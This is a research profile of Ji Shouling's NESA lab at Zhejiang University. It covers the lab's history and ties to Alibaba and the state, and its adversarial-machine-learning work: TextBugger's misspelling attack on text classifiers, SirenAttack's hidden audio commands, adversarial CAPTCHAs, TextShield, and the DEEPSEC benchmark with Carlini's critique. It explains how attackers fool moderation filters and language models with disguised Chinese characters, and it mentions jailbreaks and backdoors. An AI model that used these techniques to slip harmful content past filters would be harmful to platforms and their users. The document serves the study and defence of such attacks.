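# Ji Shouling's NESA lab at Zhejiang University and its research on attacks against machine learning and language models

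## Ji Shouling, the NESA lab and its ties to Chinese industry and the state

NESA, short for "Network SystEm Security & PrivAcy", is a computer security research lab at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, the eastern Chinese city where the e-commerce company Alibaba has its headquarters. Its director is Ji Shouling, a professor of computer science who publishes in English as "Shouling Ji". Much of the lab's work involves finding flaws in operating systems, in the firmware of connected devices and in the ways organisations share personal data. Since 2018, a growing share of its research has dealt with attacks on machine learning models, from text classifiers that a misspelling can fool to AI agents that follow instructions hidden in a web page.

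NESA Lab divides its research into four areas: data-driven security, AI and security, software and system security, and big data mining. It groups adversarial learning, the study of how to fool models, with smart fuzzing. Fuzzing tests an ordinary program by feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs until something breaks, and smart fuzzing selects those inputs more carefully. The lab's "AI security" therefore includes both the security of AI and the use of AI to find bugs in other software, and often the same people do both.

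### From sensor networks to machine learning

Ji, born in 1986, earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Heilongjiang University in north-eastern China. According to NESA Lab's *Shouling Ji 纪守领*, he then received two doctorates in the United States, one in computer science from Georgia State University and one in electrical and computer engineering from the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). He was a research intern at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center and still holds an adjunct post at Georgia Tech.

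Ji's first papers, from 2012 to 2014, were mostly about wireless networks, for instance how to schedule radio transmissions so that readings from many sensors reach a base station. Around 2015 he turned to passwords and to de-anonymisation, which means identifying people in data that has had the names removed. Suppose a phone company releases its call records with a number in place of every name. The records still show which customers call each other, so somebody with named data on the same people's connections, perhaps from a social network, can try to match the two and recover the names. Ji and his co-authors worked on attacks of this kind, and also on how much of a network such an attack could recover in principle. The later work on AI similarly tests systems that their owners think are safe and measures how badly they fail.

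Ji's profile does not say when he moved to Hangzhou. An author database, on its page *Shouling Ji*, dates his Georgia Tech doctorate to 2016. The oldest item on NESA Lab's news page is from 22 July of that year, and the first visitor to "the NESA Lab" came in December. The lab was therefore running under its present name by the end of 2016, and it probably started that year.

Visits in 2017 did much to shape the lab. Ting Wang, then at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, came in January and August and became the lab's closest partner on attacks against neural networks. Kangjie Lu came from Georgia Tech in June and later co-wrote many papers on bugs in operating systems. Xuhong Zhang of the University of Central Florida came in September and has now co-written dozens of the lab's papers. Ji has also written with Raheem Beyah of Georgia Tech since at least 2013, at first on wireless networks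 and lately on firmware. Bo Li, a US-based specialist in adversarial machine learning, co-wrote some of the early attack papers and two of the lab's Chinese surveys.

How big is the output? The database counts at least 389 papers by Ji between 2008 and 2025. That figure is too high, because it counts a preprint and its published version separately: MINER, a tool for testing web interfaces, appears twice under 2023. A count at the four leading security conferences is more telling. These are the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The publication list of NESA Lab gives these numbers:

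| Conference | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE S&P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| USENIX Security | 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| CCS | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| NDSS | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Thirty-four papers in four years is a lot for one group, though partners led some of them and Ji was only a co-author. The papers have also recently shifted towards AI venues. The list has a total of two papers at the machine learning conferences ICLR and ICML and the language conference ACL in 2025, and already has fifteen for 2026.

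The lab's two most prominent prizes, however, were for work outside AI. V-SHUTTLE, by Gaoning Pan and colleagues, won the best paper award at CCS in 2021. It is a fuzzer for hypervisors, the software that lets one physical computer run several virtual ones, and it tests the simulated disks and network cards that a hypervisor presents to each virtual machine. In 2025, Yuan Chen and colleagues won a distinguished paper award at IEEE S&P for finding vulnerabilities in Git Large File Storage, an extension that lets programmers store large files outside their main code repository.

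Students lead most of this work. The lab congratulated Tianyu Du and other students on its first text attack in 2018, and Du was still writing with Ji in 2026. Chenghui Shi, who led the CAPTCHA research described below, defended his doctorate in March 2024. The lab's website has no alumni page to show which graduates became professors and which went to companies.

### The attacks in plain words

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong while a person still reads, sees or hears it correctly. For example, a comment filter that blocks "idiot" may let "idi0t" through. For images, if a model f gives the picture x its correct label y, the attacker looks for a small change d such that f(x + d) is not y, although a person looking at x + d would still say y.

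How an attacker finds d depends on what he knows about the model. In a white-box attack, he knows its structure and parameters, so he can calculate which way to change each pixel's brightness to push the model towards a mistake. Changing every pixel slightly in this way is often enough to cause one. In a black-box attack, he can only send inputs and see outputs. For example, a customer of a paid moderation service can try ten spellings of an insult and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score.

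An attacker who can't see inside a black-box model can try a transfer attack, which means preparing the input on one model and then using it on another. For example, somebody might train a picture classifier at home, make an image that fools it, and upload that image to a shopping site that has its own classifier. This sometimes works because models that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The lab has examined several times how often transfer attacks work against real commercial services.

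An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. If the comment filter first runs a spell-checker that turns "idi0t" back into "idiot", an attacker who knows this will look for a misspelling that the spell-checker changes into a harmless word. Stopping only older attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works. Research on both attacks and defences usually measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the result the attacker wanted.

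A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model before anyone uses it, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A spam filter with a backdoor could sort mail correctly for years but still let through every message containing one unusual string of letters. The risk grows when people download a pre-trained model, one trained on general data, and adapt it to their own task, because they rarely know how its makers trained it.

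A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training should make it refuse. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to break into a car might explain it when the user asks for a scene in a novel.

### Alibaba and the adversarial CAPTCHA

On papers from 2019, Ji listed a joint research institute of Alibaba and Zhejiang University as a second affiliation, alongside his university department. The lab's research subjects also suggest ties to Alibaba. It published on fraud in online shopping in 2018 and 2019, and later on fraud in deposit-free leasing and online microfinance, which are problems for a company that runs shops and payment systems. V-SHUTTLE had co-authors from Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate.

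The best documented product of the relationship is a CAPTCHA, one of the small puzzles, often distorted letters, that websites use to tell people from programs. Deep learning made these puzzles much easier for programs to solve. In *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed that websites defend their puzzles with adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly so that a neural network misreads them. People can still read the letters, but the solving program gets them wrong.

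This differs from ordinary research on adversarial images. The change can be visible, because people don't mind a CAPTCHA that looks a little dirty as long as they can read it, and this gives the designer more room. But a solver will usually clean up the picture before reading it, for example by smoothing it or reducing it to black and white, which can wipe out a delicate change. The website also cannot know which solver it faces, so it has to mount a transfer attack against an unknown model.

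Shi and colleagues built aCAPTCHA, a system for text and image puzzles that combines 12 ways of generating adversarial CAPTCHAs, eight of them new, with 10 image preprocessing techniques and nine CAPTCHA attacks. In their tests, the adversarial puzzles were significantly more secure than normal ones and about as easy for people to use. They released the code, trained models and data. On 4 January 2019, NESA Lab announced that Alibaba's e-commerce platform was using the system.

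A second paper, *Text Captcha Is Dead?*, accepted by CCS in 2020, studied the idea on live traffic. Its authors included Yuefeng Chen and Yuan He of Alibaba. The researchers served the altered images to visitors whom the platform's existing detection system had marked as suspicious. The answers showed how well the attackers' solvers were working, so the researchers could adjust the next images accordingly. The attackers' success rate fell significantly. Such evidence is rare, since most papers on adversarial examples test against models that the researchers chose themselves. However, the result depends on how accurately the platform identified bots.

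It also doesn't settle how long the advantage lasts. Attackers can collect the altered puzzles, label them and train a new solver on them, which is the simplest kind of adaptive attack. *A Survey of Adversarial CAPTCHAs on its History, Classification and Generation* (2023) cites both of the lab's papers and a 2020 paper by Dongbin Na and colleagues whose title describes "an efficient scheme to bypass adversarial CAPTCHAs". The feedback from live answers is a sensible response, but the website would have to keep updating its puzzles as attackers retrain their solvers. Adversarial images also won't stop people who solve CAPTCHAs for money. The lab knew that trade well from a 2019 study of underground CAPTCHA-solving services by Haiqin Weng and colleagues.

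### The state, the surveys and the neighbours

Ji first received state support while abroad, through a 2012 Chinese government award for outstanding self-funded students overseas. In February 2018 NESA Lab reported that he had been selected for the "National 1000 Young Talents Program", a state scheme for recruiting young scientists from foreign universities. He is also the last of nine authors on *A Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges state funding from the National Key Research and Development Program and the National Natural Science Foundation. The acknowledgement does not specify which grants are his.

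The survey is one of a series in Chinese, which readers abroad can easily overlook. In June 2018 Xiang Ling, Ji and Kui Ren introduced adversarial examples to readers of the *Communications of the CCF*, the magazine of the China Computer Federation. Surveys followed on the interpretability of machine learning and the risks of AI systems (2019), the security and privacy of machine learning and deepfakes (2020), and the robustness of deep learning models (2021). Jiang and colleagues extend the series to language models. They start with the older threats of adversarial examples, backdoors and poisoned training data, and follow them through three successive ways of using a language model: fine-tuning it for a task, steering it with prompts, and training it to follow instructions. They then cover newer threats and privacy. This order presents much of the danger in chatbots as a continuation of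 older threats, which suits a lab that had worked on text classifiers before chatbots arrived.

Kui Ren, Ji's co-author in 2018, heads a much larger operation at the same university. He is dean of the College of Computer Science and Technology, where Ji is a professor, and leads a cybersecurity research centre founded in 2017. The centre's team profile, 浙江大学网络空间安全研究中心's *网络空间安全研究中心团队情况介绍表*, lists 35 members, not including Ji. In it, the centre claims more than 80 national and provincial projects, over ten joint platforms with partners such as Huawei, Alibaba, Ant Group and China Unicom, and a part in writing 30 standards. Ren also sits on national committees for data policy and data standards, and is executive deputy director of a state laboratory for blockchain and data security, the 区块链与数据安全全国重点实验室. Ji's own profile lists no standards work, policy role or start-up.

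The separation is less clear in the research. Kai Bu, a member of Ren's centre, co-wrote *Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, and Zhenguang Liu, another member, has written with Ji on deepfakes and on flaws in blockchain programs.

The System Software and Security Laboratory (系统软件与安全实验室) at Fudan University in Shanghai maintains a public safety ranking of general-purpose language models, another for web agents, and a test set tied to a national standard for language models. NESA, by contrast, mainly produces papers and research code. Xudong Pan, Mi Zhang and Min Yang of Fudan also co-wrote a 2024 paper with Chenghui Shi and Ji on backdoors in federated learning, where many parties train one model without pooling their data.

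The only available comparison with Tsinghua University in Beijing is a crude one based on CSRankings, which counts papers at selected conferences. An earlier profile of Zhejiang University's Cyberspace Security Research Center (浙江大学网络空间安全研究中心), from about 2021, lists Zhejiang and Tsinghua as tied for first in Asia and seventh in the world for security. In a later version, Zhejiang claimed second place in the world for 2024, based on papers from the previous three years and with mobile computing included. The rankings cover whole universities, and counting papers favors a university with a lab as prolific as Ji's.

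## Fooling text and speech systems, 2018 to 2020

The lab's first text attack, TextBugger, misspells or replaces a few words so that a classifier mislabels the text. Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) described it in *TEXTBUGGER*, a paper for the NDSS conference of February 2019. Attacks on images were already common, but text is harder to alter unnoticed because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while an image has thousands of pixels that can each change by an invisible amount.

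Misspelling words avoids this problem because most classifiers of the time had a fixed vocabulary. They turned each known word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and gave every other word the same "unknown" embedding. A person can still understand "terrib1e", but such a classifier can't distinguish it from any other unknown word.

### How TextBugger chooses its edits

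Suppose a black-box attacker wants a sentiment service to label a negative film review as positive. TextBugger first submits each sentence of the review separately, and the service returns a label and a confidence score for each. It sets aside the sentences that aren't labeled negative and ranks the rest by the service's confidence. Most sentences in a review only describe the film, so the attack saves effort by starting with the few that express the opinion.

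TextBugger then deletes one word at a time and records how far the confidence falls. If F_y is the model's confidence in the correct label y, the score of word number j in a text of m words is:

C(w_j) = F_y(w_1, …, w_m) − F_y(w_1, …, w_(j−1), w_(j+1), …, w_m)

A high score means the label depends heavily on that word. TextBugger tries five edits on each word, starting with the highest-scoring one: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike or a keyboard neighbour, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. For "foolish", the results might be "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly".

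TextBugger keeps the edit that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word. It succeeds as soon as the label changes and fails if the new text differs too much from the original. To measure the difference, it uses a separate model to turn each text into a vector. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors must stay above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

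The white-box version makes the same edits but ranks words by gradient. It calculates ∂F_y(x)/∂x_i, the rate at which the confidence changes as the embedding of word i changes. It needs no trial deletions or sentence ranking, and it can produce hundreds of altered texts in a second.

In one example from the TextBugger paper, Amazon's service rated a review of a Jodie Foster film 100% negative. TextBugger put look-alike characters into "Unfortunately" and "terrible" and split "weak" into "wea k". The service then rated the review 89% positive, although it was still clearly negative to a human reader.

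### Results against commercial services

Li and colleagues tested the black-box attack on nine online sentiment services and on fastText, a model Facebook released for download. They used IMDB reviews, which average 216 words, and Rotten Tomatoes snippets, which average 32. The baseline was DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that picks its misspellings at random. The table gives attack success rates on IMDB for five of the ten targets, and the last column shows the effect of a spell-checker.

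| Target | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | Words TextBugger changed | TextBugger after spell-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 68.1% | 100% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 100% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| fastText | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 21.1% |
| Google | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |

Amazon's 1.2% comes to two or three words per review. On the Rotten Tomatoes snippets, TextBugger succeeded against Azure 96.8% of the time by changing 4.2% of the words, or little more than one word per snippet. The choice of words matters a lot. In the white-box tests, changing a random 10% of the words in film reviews never flipped more than 2.7% of the labels.

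Detectors of toxic comments held up better. The attack succeeded against Google's Perspective 60.1% of the time and against ParallelDots, the weakest of the five detectors, 82.1% of the time. It succeeded against Aylien's detector 68.4% of the time, but only by changing 32% of the words, which almost any reader would notice. Some targets were also inaccurate even without an attack. ParallelDots labelled only 54.5% of the unaltered Rotten Tomatoes snippets correctly, so flipping its answers is weak evidence of how stronger systems would perform.

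An attacker gains a lot from being able to query the target system. When the researchers altered IMDB reviews to fool their own models and then submitted them to the commercial systems, these transfer attacks succeeded only 14.5% to 31.4% of the time.

To test whether people could still read the altered texts correctly, the researchers showed 500 original and 500 altered texts to 297 online workers. The workers gave the expected label to 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the altered texts. They spotted 30.1% of the planted errors and 38.0% of the errors that were already there. Inserted spaces were the easiest to notice and replaced words the hardest.

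The spell-checker, a context-aware Microsoft service, removed most of the attack's success on film reviews but was less effective on toxic comments, where the success rate against Perspective fell only from 60.1% to 35.6%. It corrected fewer than 10% of the replaced words because replacements such as "silly" are correctly spelled. Li and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use more of these replacements, but they didn't test that adaptive attack.

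Their other defence was adversarial training, which adds altered texts with the correct labels to the training data. It cut the attack's success rate against one IMDB model from 86.7% to 11.6%, while accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 90.7% to 88.6%. However, the defender had examples of the same attack to train on, which a real attacker would be unlikely to supply.

### Later assessments of adversarial text

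TextBugger soon became a standard tool. Researchers can run it from the open-source toolkits TextAttack and OpenAttack, and Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used it as the typo attack in *Adversarial GLUE*, a harder version of a well-known set of language-understanding tests. Bo Li co-authored both TextBugger and the benchmark.

To build it, the team ran several attacks and discarded most of the altered texts. Each text had to fool two models besides the one it was made for, and word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words. At least four of five human annotators then had to give the text its original label. Between 87% and 93% of TextBugger's successful attacks failed these tests, depending on the task.

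The paper's detailed breakdown is more favorable to the attacks than its abstract. According to the abstract, around 90% of adversarial texts change the meaning or mislead people. But automatic filtering removed 60% to 80% of examples across all the attacks, because they didn't transfer or changed too many words, and an attacker who can query the target doesn't need transfer. Wang and colleagues judged TextBugger the "most effective and valid" of the attacks they compared. After filtering, it had the highest success rate on three of the five tasks and the best agreement between annotators on four.

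Other researchers set stricter standards. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, wanted altered texts to keep their meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original spelling and look unsuspicious. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives a practical reason to avoid grammatical errors, which is that a grammar checker can easily catch them. TextBugger's misspellings are vulnerable to a similar check, as its own spell-checking results had shown. But someone trying to get an insult past a filter doesn't care about grammar as long as the victim understands the insult.

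Claims that people don't notice the changes have held up less well. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) studied attacks that avoid obvious typos by replacing whole words. Participants thought a computer had altered 60.33% of the adversarial texts, and they found 45.28% of the changed words in those texts.

### SirenAttack: hiding commands in sound

Du, Ji and colleagues (2019) moved from text to audio in *SirenAttack*, a preprint that led to a paper at the ASIACCS conference in 2020. The attacker adds faint noise to a recording so that people hear the original words but a speech system recognizes different ones. A typical recording has 16,000 values per second, so the number of possible noises is enormous.

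SirenAttack uses particle swarm optimisation, a method modelled on flocks of birds, to search for a noise that will fool the system. It starts with 25 random noises, called "particles", adds each to the recording, and scores the results by how close the system comes to the output the attacker wants. Each particle then moves partly towards its own best position so far and partly towards the best position any particle has found. After 30 rounds, the best noise goes into a new swarm and the search starts again. The search doesn't need access to the inside of the model.

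With white-box access, the swarm only has to find a rough solution. Once its progress slows, the attack switches to gradients and adjusts the noise directly, with a penalty on loudness. In the black-box case, the swarm must do the whole job, and the score it tries to reduce is:

g = max(highest confidence in any other label − confidence in the target label, 0)

This reaches zero when the target label wins. The attacker therefore needs a system that reports its confidence in each label.

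For the white-box test, Du and colleagues attacked an open-source version of Baidu's DeepSpeech, which transcribes free-form speech. They tried to alter 200 recordings from two public collections so that DeepSpeech would transcribe them as phone commands. Every attempt worked, after an average of 26 minutes on one collection and 32 on the other. DeepSpeech transcribed one altered recording, of a sentence about a boy, an old man and hidden treasure, as "clear SMS history from my phone". SirenAttack reached full success after 79 rounds, a modest gain over the 94 needed by an earlier gradient attack from Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

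The black-box tests covered more kinds of system:

| Task | Attack success rate, by model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Recognising spoken commands | 83.6% to 95.3% |
| Identifying the speaker | 91.7% to 99.5% |
| Classifying sounds such as gunshots | 80.0% to 92.7% |
| Classifying music by genre | 89.3% to 91.2% |

In these tasks the model chooses from a fixed list, such as ten speakers, so it is much easier to fool than a model that transcribes freely. The researchers had also trained most of the victim models themselves. Commercial speech services return only a transcript, so the researchers could not run their black-box search on them directly. Du and colleagues instead tried a transfer attack with 500 altered recordings of single words. These produced the intended word 10% of the time on Google's service, 14% on Microsoft's and 20.4% on IBM's. The rate was highest, at 39.6%, on Sphinx, an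 open-source recogniser.

The abstract overstates the result when it calls the altered audio "indistinguishable" from the original. In a test with 200 native English speakers, listeners correctly identified 92.0% of the altered words, against 93.5% of the originals, and nobody heard the word the attacker had planted. However, 38.5% found the altered recordings a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy. Most of them attributed the noise to something other than the recording, such as their loudspeaker.

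The preprint also did not test whether the attack works over the air. Du and colleagues fed the audio file straight into the victim model and left playback through a loudspeaker to future work. Direct input is realistic for a website that screens uploaded audio, but sound reaching a voice assistant would pass through a loudspeaker, an echoing room and a microphone, any of which might spoil the adversarial noise. Even light processing, which replaced each value with an average of its neighbours, cut the attack's success rate on one set of commands from 95.3% to 20.6%. As with TextBugger, nobody tested an adaptive attack.

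### TextShield: defending Chinese moderation

Li, Du and colleagues (2020) developed TextShield with Alibaba staff in response to the lab's own text attack, and described it in *TEXTSHIELD*, presented at USENIX Security. TextShield protects classifiers that detect abuse and pornography in Chinese posts, and it was tested against an adaptive attack.

Chinese offers far more ways to evade a filter than English does. It has more than 50,000 characters, many of which look or sound alike. A gambling advertiser can write 赌博 ("gambling") as 堵搏, which looks similar but means nothing. Someone selling pornography can replace 色情 ("pornography") with 涩情, which sounds the same, or write it in Latin letters as "se qing". Writers can also split a character into its components. These changes are hard for spell-checkers to handle because written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program can't easily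 tell where a wrong word begins and ends.

TextShield first translates disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. The researchers automatically altered normal sentences and trained a translation model on two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. The model reads the whole disguised sentence and generates the most probable original, character by character.

The translator misses some disguises, so the next stage represents each remaining character with three vectors, for meaning, shape and sound. TextShield learns the meaning vector from the characters that usually surround the character. It gets the shape vector by drawing the character as a 24-by-24-pixel picture and passing it through a small image-recognition network. It learns the sound vector from the character's pinyin, the standard Latin spelling of Chinese. A look-alike should then have a similar shape vector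 to the original, and a sound-alike should have a similar sound vector, even if the meanings are unrelated.

The classifier receives all three kinds of vector. One design of TextShield joins them end to end, and the other runs each kind through its own network before joining the results. Neither design was consistently better.

To test the system on real evasion, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts that users had disguised by hand. They also ran an adaptive attack using a Chinese version of TextBugger, which could query the classifier and its defences as a single system and make at most four changes. The table shows results for one type of classifier on abuse detection, using the second way of combining the vectors.

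| Defence | Disguised posts caught (one alteration) | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 86.0% |
| Existing spelling corrector (Pycorrector) | 49.1% | 83.0% |
| Three vectors only | 71.4% | 62.2% |
| Translation only | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Both | 92.2% | 21.9% |

Translation and the vectors both helped, but translation helped more. The full system caught 94.4% of such pornographic posts, up from 49.6%. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most two percentage points. The same attack succeeded between 81.4% and 93.8% of the time against four commercial services, from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease. The researchers were adding TextShield to Alibaba's service when the paper appeared.

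These are strong results for a defence under adaptive attack, but the attack used the same six kinds of edit that the researchers had used to train the translator. They justified this by showing that over 98% of a sample of real disguises belonged to those six kinds. Still, people invent new disguises once the old ones stop working, and the tests don't show how well TextShield would work against those. The translator was already weak on sound-alikes, restoring fewer than 20% of them in the abusive posts. The researchers also left white-box attacks for later work.

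### Moderation with language models

Platforms now often use large language models to moderate posts, alongside the older classifiers or in their place. According to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), an automated moderator typically screens each post first and may pass doubtful cases to people.

The weakness to crude misspellings that TextBugger exploited in 2018 has largely gone from large language models. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many of them still performed well when nearly every word had its letters shuffled, or when invisible characters far outnumbered visible ones. Language models split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces instead of marking them "unknown", and they cope well even when the pieces are chaotic.

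Language models still misjudge disguised Chinese text. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They split characters into their parts or replaced the parts with symbols from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") became 力口, or カロ in Japanese letters. Two human readers recovered 99.13% of the original characters. Compared with their results on the unaltered text, the models missed harmful posts 6.1 percentage points more often and wrongly flagged harmless posts 4.7 points more often. They also got wrong 24.3% of the decisions they had previously got right. Overall accuracy fell by only five points because some wrong answers became right, so part of the 24.3% reflects instability rather than successful evasion.

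These figures are mild compared with the 86% that TextBugger achieved against an undefended Chinese classifier, but Wang and colleagues applied fixed rules, whereas TextBugger queries its target and keeps whatever works best. An attacker who queried a current model this way would probably do better than the benchmark suggests.

Simple fixes have worked poorly. Models warned about disguised characters kept 77.6% of their correct decisions after the script-swapping edits to text, up only slightly from 76.2% without the warning. *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (2025) reports that training models on a few disguised examples made them flag normal posts as toxic. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that giving language models the pinyin alongside the text made them worse at recognising sound-alike insults. TextShield also used pinyin, but its classifier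 learned how to use it during training.

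## DEEPSEC, misleading explanations and backdoors, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 researchers had published many ways of altering images to fool a classifier and many defences, but they had usually tested them on different models with different settings. In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) tried to compare them on a single platform. They presented the results at IEEE S&P in May 2019. Bo Li and Ting Wang were among the co-authors.

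The comparison used two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and trucks). The researchers first trained ordinary classifiers, then attacked them in 16 ways and saved the altered images. Half the attacks were meant to cause any mistake, and half to produce a particular wrong label. The researchers then built 13 defences and tested each one on the saved images. Ten of the defences are designed to label altered images correctly, and the other three only to detect them.

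Ling and colleagues also scored attacks on ten measures, including how often they worked, how visible the changes were, whether they survived blurring or compression, and how long they took to compute. They used five more measures to assess how a defence affected the model's ordinary performance, for instance how much accuracy it lost.

DEEPSEC concluded that attacks face a trade-off between fooling the model and staying hidden, and that most defences stop only some kinds of attack. Larger changes to an input were not always easier to detect. Combining several defences improved the worst result but not the overall one. The paper's description of the defences as "more or less" effective drew the most criticism.

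### Carlini's critique

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher known for breaking published defences, posted a series of complaints on the project's code page on 26 February 2019. He gathered them that May in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (2019) and brought a poster of it to the same conference.

His main objection was that DEEPSEC never attacked the defended models. Suppose a defender retrains a digit classifier, which changes its parameters. DEEPSEC tested the new classifier with images calculated to fool the old one. Those images may fail to transfer, but an attacker who has the new classifier can calculate new ones. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compares such a defense to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in a strange order. No existing malware would run on it, but it would be no more secure once somebody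 wrote malware for it.

Xiang Ling, the first author, replied on the code page that the paper had stated this limit. The paper considered "non-adaptive and white-box" attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the model but is unaware of any defence. Ling added that an adaptive attack depends on the skill of the person who designs it, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best possible. Adaptive attacks are difficult for a platform like DEEPSEC because they need tuning by hand for each defence.

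But Carlini's complaint about the word "white-box" didn't depend on adaptive attacks. A standard attack can be run unchanged on the defended model using that model's own parameters, which would make it both non-adaptive and white-box. DEEPSEC's attacker had white-box access only to the undefended model, so the attacks on the defended model were transfer attacks, made without querying it. Ling said that users could run the code on most of the defended models by swapping in a different model file. If so, the researchers could have reported those results themselves, at least for the defences that work by retraining.

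The label also affected how others used the paper. By mid-March, before the paper's own conference had taken place, Carlini reported that a speaker at NDSS had quoted it as evidence that existing defences work against white-box attacks.

### Why an average misleads

DEEPSEC ranked defences by their average performance against all the attacks. A toy example with two attacks shows the problem:

| | Attack 1 succeeds | Attack 2 succeeds | Average | Attacker's best choice |
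|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Defence B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker facing A will use attack 2 and succeed every time, even though A looks safer on average. Against B, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time with either attack, and trying both doesn't help if they fool the same images.

This affected DEEPSEC's CIFAR-10 ranking, where a simple form of adversarial training had the highest average. As Carlini pointed out, real attacks had already shown this defence to be weaker than a later version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. The averages also mixed attackers with different limits, such as one who may change every pixel slightly and one who may change only a few pixels but by any amount. A defence's score therefore measured how well it did against an attacker who picks a method at random.

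Ling defended the averages as a measure of "relative or statistical security", writing that Windows 10 is safer than Windows XP although neither is safe from every attack. Carlini answered in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019) that worst-case tests can also rank imperfect defences. Under the strongest attacks that could change each pixel only slightly, Madry's model still labelled about 45% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while PixelDefend, another defence, labelled 9% correctly. The Windows analogy also works against DEEPSEC, since criminals write attacks specifically for Windows 10 and don't just reuse those they wrote for XP.

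### Errors in the code

Some of the attacks were weaker than they should have been. The simplest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image x in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attack moves every pixel up or down by the same amount ε, whichever direction increases the error. With brightness running from 0 to 1 and ε set to 0.3, DEEPSEC's FGSM fooled the MNIST model 30.4% of the time. When Carlini wrote his own version and ran it on the same model, it succeeded 66% of the time. Three other attacks also fell short:

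| Attack on MNIST | Success in DEEPSEC | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.4% | 66% (Carlini's version) |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels a lot | 76% | 95% (CleverHans, a standard toolkit) |
| BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps | 75.6% | 100% (earlier research) |
| PGD, similar to BIM but with a random start | 82.4% | 100% (earlier research) |

Chance doesn't explain the FGSM gap. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and got an average of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 66% is almost five standard deviations above that average. But a spread that wide makes many of the smaller differences between attacks in DEEPSEC's results meaningless, and DEEPSEC reported no error bars.

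Another comparison used success rates calculated on different sets of images. A single-step attack's 39% against Madry's defence was its share of the 134 images that had already fooled the undefended model, while the repeated version's 16.3% was its share of all 1,000 images. The single-step attack therefore fooled about 52 images and the repeated one 163, although the percentages made the single-step attack look stronger.

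DEEPSEC's version of Madry's defence was also faulty. It trained on a mixture of ordinary and altered images instead of altered ones alone, used a smaller network than Madry's team recommended, and trained for 20 passes through the MNIST data instead of 83. In the discussion under Carlini's *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (2019), Ling admitted that his team had "carelessly mixed" the images and promised a correction. He defended the other two choices as fair because every defence had the same network and training time. Madry largely sided with Carlini in the discussion. He accepted that comparing defences on a fixed network could be valid, but only if the researchers retuned the defence's other settings to suit that network, since the comparison might otherwise severely weaken one of the defences.

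The two sides also disagreed about how much an attacker may change an image. DEEPSEC used limits of 0.1 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, while most research used about 0.03. Ling pointed to the original FGSM paper, which had used 0.1. Some of DEEPSEC's tests went as high as 0.6. At 0.5 or above, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey square, so mislabeling the result is not a meaningful error. Ling explained that the larger values served only to test whether bigger changes were easier to detect. Carlini asked twice for a justification of 0.6 in *Epsilon values studied are too large to be meaningful* (2019) and got none.

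### What remained of DEEPSEC

Ling replied on the code page in March 2019, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a formal answer to the May critique. The code last changed on 21 May 2019, and 15 issues were still open in August 2024, according to ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The project's front page says the authors "re-constructed" all the code for readability, but lists no corrections. The lab's project page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, still says users can find out whether a defended model resists current attacks, and doesn't mention the critique.

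Carlini was right on the central point, that DEEPSEC's results can't support a ranking of defences. He accepted that they give some evidence of which images transfer from an undefended model to a defended one. He checked only four attacks and one defence, so the quality of the remaining code is unknown, and his objections did not concern the measurements of how defences affect ordinary accuracy.

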